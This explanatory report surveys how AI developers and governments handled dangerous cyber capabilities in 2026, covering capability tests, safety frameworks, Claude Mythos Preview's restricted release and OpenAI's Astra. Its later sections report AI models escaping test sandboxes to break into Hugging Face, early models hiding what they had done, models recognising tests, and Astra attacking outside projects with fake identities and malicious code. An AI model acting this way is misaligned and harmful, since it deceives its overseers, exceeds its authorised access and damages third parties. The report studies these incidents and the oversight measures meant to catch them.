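# How governments and AI developers respond to dangerous AI capabilities before release

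## What a dangerous capability before release is, and what can be done about one

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would allow severe harm if a person misused it or if the model acted without authorisation. A capability can be dangerous even if it has not yet led to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists three areas that the main developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems of their day) all track: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the automation of AI research.

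The company that makes a model is usually the first to learn that it has a dangerous capability, because the company trains and tests the model, and often uses it internally, before releasing it. The company then has to decide whether to proceed, and governments have to decide whether to leave that choice to the company. Both questions became practical in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to defenders of computer systems, and OpenAI slowed development of Astra after a test result.

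### From training to release

A dangerous ability develops during training and may go unnoticed for a while. Engineers see general scores for checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model, but tests for dangerous abilities can come later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the AI laboratory's own set of rules, requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before it first goes to outside users, but no sooner. During training, only the developer can stop the work, and the public faces little danger unless someone steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

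A few outsiders may learn of a dangerous capability through testing, but they do not decide what happens to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Google also hires independent specialists to test its models. An internal council at Google made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its frontier model of spring 2025. Google has promised to inform government authorities when a model poses unmitigated material risks to public safety, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Apart from such promises and the duties that some laws now impose, governments depend on what developers choose to tell them.

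Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, its engineers were already using the model to debug software and move large codebases, and a team of Argon agents had worked on memory use across the company's data centres, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. A model used this way can damage real systems, including services that outsiders depend on. Yet Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. That is reasonable if the concern is malicious customers, since there are none before release, but it relies heavily on security against theft and on trustworthy staff. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, because large internal deployments of such models can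 themselves pose a risk, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

With limited access, a developer gives an unreleased model to selected outside organisations. Google runs such a scheme for what Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page calls high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Many more people then know what the model can do, and a careless or compromised partner could harm third parties with it, but the developer can still withdraw a partner's access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google gave its Argon model to Fairwind members first, while the US government had access through a voluntary process, and added it to its consumer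 app about two weeks later.

General release exposes everyone to the danger and also makes it widely known that the capability exists. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses those options, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

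### How a capability test works

Google's cyber tests, for example, are built from "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a piece of information on a simulated server and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Software around the model, called a harness, prompts it to plan and lets it run commands, write scripts and search the web. In the tests behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the results and judged whether the model had reached the company's threshold.

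A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model would succeed at some challenge once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten attempts and 87% for two hundred. Even two hundred failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 1.5%, which would be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

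Repetition is only the crudest way to get more out of a model. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, points out that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, different fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or more tools. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the public summary of that model and its test results, notes that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come to score significantly higher on cyber challenges than first reported, probably because of better late-stage training and a better harness. Google's testers try to allow for such gains by adding tools and computing power, but the company concedes that others may work much harder than it does to draw out an ability. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of that model's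 safety report, found that such recognition was much more common than before and that its effect on the results was unclear.

A test score gives a lower bound on how well a model can do on the test, but the test is only a stand-in for a more harmful task. A model may do well because it has memorised similar problems or found a shortcut. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its eleven hard challenges through shortcuts that the testers had not intended, though the experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. More importantly, most tests are deliberately easier than the real crime. A model that fails the easier version will presumably fail the real one too, but a model that passes may still be unable to commit the crime, so testers need a harder test to find out.

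In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposes preparing "limit evals" for this situation, which are the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. One such test might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky advises acting as though the model may well have it.

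Google DeepMind uses the label "we cannot rule it out" when its evidence does not show that a model is below a threshold, and it adds safeguards accordingly. The company could not at first rule out that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but later analysis persuaded it that the model had not. People outside the company cannot tell from the label alone whether a model is almost certainly over the threshold or its testers ran out of hard questions.

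### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes capability thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not. Part of the attraction is that people can sign the same document even if they disagree about when, or whether, the danger will arrive.

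Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Commitments to stop are less common. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which nine of twelve companies' policies set out conditions for halting deployment and eight set out conditions for halting development.

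Developers' thresholds differ. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. A model reaches Google's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore be "High" at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google.

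Anterola and colleagues would translate all of this into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They then multiply the AI-assisted total by a factor for how widely the model is available. Their numbers are illustrative guesses, but under this formula a developer can reduce expected harm by restricting access, without making the model less capable.

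People disagree about who should draw these lines. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies with a stake in release should not decide alone what counts as safe enough, and that food and drug regulation abandoned that arrangement long ago. One case they had in mind was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's early warning

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published no safety report for the model, which critics said broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The test results Google later published included a warning, so people were using the model before the public learned of the warning.

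The warning concerned a threshold called Cyber Uplift Level 1. At the time, Google defined this level as the ability to assist high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their overall cost to a tenth or less of what it would be with the AI tools of 2024. Google also sets an alert threshold significantly below each such level, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model built before the next round of tests should reach the level itself. This assumes that abilities grow without sudden jumps.

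Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold. On challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using hacking tools, and staying hidden, it solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. The company concluded that the model was below Level 1 but that a revision "in the next few months" might reach it. It left the model in use, began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In May it reran some of the cyber tests on an updated version, found similar performance, and released that version too.

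Google was following its own rules here, which require it to prepare when a model meets an alert threshold but not to hold anything back. In September 2025 it rewrote its framework and changed the definition of Level 1 from a tenfold cut in cost to the "severe scale" wording. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges and again met the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and Google judged it below Level 1 and fit for release. The new challenges are a more realistic test, which counts in Google's favour. But Google judged the two models against different definitions, so the second verdict does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached Level 1 as defined in spring 2025. The current framework also lets Google respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical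 level and the risk is acceptable.

By September 2026, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching Level 1. This time, Google gave the model to defenders first.

### The scale of responses

A developer or government that learns of a dangerous capability has roughly six options, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Response | What happens | Who then has the capability |
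|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Training and release go ahead as planned | Everyone |
| Monitor | The developer tests more often and watches how people use the model | Everyone who has access, under watch |
| Limit access | Only chosen outside organisations get the model | The developer and its partners |
| Delay release | The developer holds the model back until safeguards are ready | The developer |
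| Pause training | The developer stops before the ability is complete | Nobody, for now |
| Prohibit | A government, or several, forbid anyone to create or spread it | Nobody, if the ban holds |

Managed tolerance means letting a dangerous capability exist under conditions such as limited access, monitoring and time for defenders to prepare. It covers the three responses from monitoring to delay. Prevention, which includes pausing and prohibition, means stopping the capability from being created, completed or spread. Carrying on is tolerance without conditions. The distinction between tolerance and prevention is not always clear. A delay that never ends prevents spread, at least from that developer, and a pause that begins after the capability has appeared prevents little unless the developer also deletes or locks away the model. Under Karnofsky's version of an if-then commitment, a developer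 that cannot protect a model able to guide someone to a weapon of mass destruction should not even store it, which in practice means pausing when the warning signs appear.

Much of the argument between the two sides is about whether somebody else will soon build the same thing, a question that predates the present frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but withheld the full version for fear that it would be used for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. The company wanted to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, while outside researchers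 studied the risks. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. It released the full model in November. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous size, and another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that the feared harms failed to appear partly because alternatives were already available, in which case the delay may have made little difference. By 2024 a programmer could reproduce the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) noted.

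## Claude Mythos Preview: kept from the public and given to defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it would not offer the model to the public. The nearest precedent was GPT-2 in 2019, but Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did not know then what its text generator might do, whereas Anthropic already knew of thousands of unpatched flaws in widely used software and had a model that could turn such flaws into working attacks.

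### What the model could do

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker needs a flaw and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos Preview could find flaws and write exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In all, the model had identified thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had checked only 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, so the total is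 an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

The clearest comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, came from tests on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in version 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then tested how well its models could write exploits for the old version. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's tests, lists 250 trials for Mythos Preview, a success rate of about 72%.

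That figure overstates the danger to someone browsing with Firefox. The test used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox (a barrier that confines the damage a malicious page can do) and other defences around it. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

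In a broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. Mythos Preview took complete control of a program ten times, each time on fully updated software, while Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to hack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also make the model better at repairing software. If they are right, leaving hacking out of the training is not enough to prevent the ability, whether a developer does so by choice or because a rule requires it. The ability was also easy to use. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

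The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

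A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and, in 3 of 10, completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. A test result may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

### A decision outside the rules

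The System Card states in a footnote that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The framework had no cyber threshold, and Anthropic judged the danger of catastrophe to be low for the risks it did cover, such as biological weapons. The company withheld the model on its own judgment, which may well have been good, but no published rule required it to do so or set the conditions for a later release.

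Anthropic published the System Card anyway, its first for a model not on general sale, because it wanted to document the model while it prepared safeguards for later ones. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic published the risk discussion required by the framework too late, after partner organisations already had the model.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company worried that the model could damage its internal systems, so it first held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. The model passed, but early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also the one that probably posed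 the greatest risk of harmful behaviour, because people give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch page, *Project Glasswing*, names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

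Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Automatic monitors looked for signs of misuse, but Anthropic did not block the requests they flagged, because a defender testing a system may make the same requests as an attacker. The scheme's safety therefore depended mainly on which partners Anthropic chose and how secure those partners were.

The model was kept from the public because Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might have the advantage at first, and they wanted the most important software repaired before other companies offered similar models. They expect such models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, as earlier tools that search for flaws automatically did.

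On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

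### Finding flaws and fixing them

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It did not say how many of these the partners had repaired. Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said its latest release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

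Anthropic did publish patch counts for a separate project, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs itself. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard, which also includes flaws found by its other models.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
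|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High and critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May | All severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | All severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before the finder of a flaw makes it public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some patches. And maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

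By November the first reason no longer applied to the flaws reported in the spring. The 629 patches Anthropic knew of could have fixed at most 39% of the flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier. Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of those may be mistaken and need no patch. Patches protect users only once installed, and the count does not cover installation.

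The delay seems to have helped large companies most, because they can pay engineers to repair their code. It helped volunteer projects much less, even though those companies depend on their software. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Latta had warned that reporting and patching "may struggle to keep pace" with discovery. Anthropic's initial funding was also better suited to finding flaws than to fixing them. Partners could use their credits to have the model write patches, but for open-source software someone still has to review and publish each patch. The $4 million in donations was small next to the credits. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards disclosure and repair.

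Outsiders have had trouble checking the larger claims. Anthropic could not describe unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of its findings that will let readers confirm later that it had them at the time. VulnCheck, a security company, was unimpressed that the dashboard still publicly listed only 27 repaired flaws nearly three weeks after it appeared, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories.

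### Objections to the scheme

Anthropic, a private company, had decided whom to protect first. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the programme excluded many organisations, large and small, that had flaws of their own. His office published the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks outside the programme depended on partners like it for warnings about software they all used, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

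In April, members of Congress complained in a letter that the Defense Department could not test its own systems with Mythos Preview because the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. By mid-May the department was apparently taking part in the programme, since Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* listed it as a member, citing The Wall Street Journal.

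Anthropic answered the charge of favouritism with the June expansion and the principle behind it, which was to start where a successful attack would hurt the most people. This makes sense for shared software, because a repair to a browser or to Linux protects everyone who installs it, partner or not. But it doesn't help a hospital or town that runs its own unusual software or installs updates late. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had offered them to about 200 organisations.

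The programme's confidentiality terms made things worse for organisations left out of it. Partners could not share their findings outside the programme, so a utility that discovered a dangerous flaw could not warn a smaller, excluded one that used the same system. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for secrecy. They feared that sensitive findings would leak and that attackers would target known members. New terms let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies and the public, provided they follow the usual rules on giving maintainers time to make repairs. Those rules already deal with most of the danger of leaks, so the original ban was probably broader than necessary.

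Gottheimer's office credits his letter for the change, but Quartz reported that he sent it on Monday 18 May and that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Other lawmakers and critics had been pressing for the same change, and their pressure may have mattered more than the letter.

Some critics suspected that the warnings also served as advertising. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, an article for the security firm Airbus Protect, urged companies to "look past the marketing" to the practical burdens of such a model. Anthropic did stand to gain, because the programme showed off its best model to some of the world's largest technology companies. But outside evidence supports a good part of what the warnings claimed.

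The most thorough check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, newly published serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations may have been spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model beat earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer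 false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. These are still valuable when human checking limits the pace of the work.

The remaining objection was that withholding one model achieves little if rivals soon build another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first Mythos checkpoint had a month before. According to Epoch AI, that early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version partners received was considerably stronger. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, and it gave this as a reason to hurry defenders. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much defenders can repair in that time, and the November figures for open-source software are discouraging.

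### Fable 5

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Its system card describes two configurations. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, has safeguards against dangerous uses. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and at first went only to a small group of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said that the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The change was even faster by Anthropic's own statements. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed them. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough for general release.

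Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic settled for less than it had wanted in early June, which was safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. The safeguards it released were strong but deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

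Fable 5 came out before the customary 90 days for repairs had passed. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 7 April had until 6 July to fix it, four weeks after the release. Public safety now depended largely on the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to get around them. Outsiders did try in a separate bounty programme, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, though AISI made progress towards one in brief testing.

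Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such methods. It hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help with this, it began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company has since restored it.

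## OpenAI's Astra: development slowed after a test result

No published rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did have a rule for models with extreme cyber abilities. OpenAI first applied it in August 2026, to Astra, which was still in development. The company delayed parts of the work, tightened its controls and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the test result.

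### The testing incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI also slowed development because of an incident in July, when several of its models escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, and nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI had given the model problems it could not solve, and it searched for the answers on other companies' systems. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have because the company wanted to measure what its models could do.

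Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but they did not have to break out, because they had internet access by mistake, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Safeguards that start at release come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because these models reached outside systems while they were still being tested and without anyone stealing their weights.

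In its research clusters, OpenAI first stopped all runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI did not publish the exact dates, but the Associated Press reported that the halt began in July (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), so at least some of it came before the Astra result.

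### From the test result to the release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

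- With no human help, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

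OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security controls. The controls included isolated testing environments, limits on network access and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). Work that met the controls continued, and so did testing. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay while the administration was still designing its own review process.

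On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs tested how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI was also moving Astra workloads to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research, but a "significant number" had not yet moved.

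The same post describes the new monitoring, in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The most serious alerts page members of the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run, which gives a developer in a race a reason to monitor less.

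OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

The public release followed two days later, without the most advanced cyber features. A small group of testers got those first. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

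Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would block some harmless work. The safeguards could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also conceded in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that they would hinder some defenders. Its researcher Fouad Matin explained in the article that the abilities that help defenders could also make attackers more effective.

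### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's standard test of exploit writing had become too easy to be useful. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort tested. But some of the flaws were old enough to have appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

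OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two unreported flaws. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because the model could not have memorised the answers, but it covers only one piece of software.

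Other tests were broader. OpenAI ran the first two tests in this table, and Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran the others.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
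| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks, at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The most direct evidence for the rating came from a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

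Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

The published evidence shows that Astra broke into two hardened critical systems, and that an outside tester could not get it to succeed against the best-defended targets. That does not quite establish that it can break into "many" such systems, though OpenAI may have had further evidence that it could not publish without exposing unrepaired flaws. The Critical rating was sensible either way, because missing a real danger could leave a very capable attacker running under controls designed for weaker models, whereas an unnecessary rating delays a company by some weeks and uses some computing power.

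### How far the safeguard tests go

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers, people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

The headline figure for misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals, about 88% to 94% and 54% to 64%, are far apart, so chance does not explain the gap. The choice of requests explains part of it, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written them to defeat earlier models and GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. In Astra's favour, half the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

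An 8.5% failure rate would still be high if refusals were the only defence. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making eight attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out the classifiers that block harmful answers and the staff who suspend accounts. Four outside companies tested the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them. These results suggest that breaking the safeguards takes skill and effort, but they don't rule out that someone will manage it.

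Unauthorised actions are harder to test for, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from the hacking test involved in it and placed a target in the surrounding software. A model could attack the target to get the answer instead of solving the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55% of attempts and Astra never did.

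The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test, with a less reassuring result. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs, it created fake identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs. Clear limits evidently help a great deal, but the problems in July began when models went beyond limits that OpenAI thought it had enforced.

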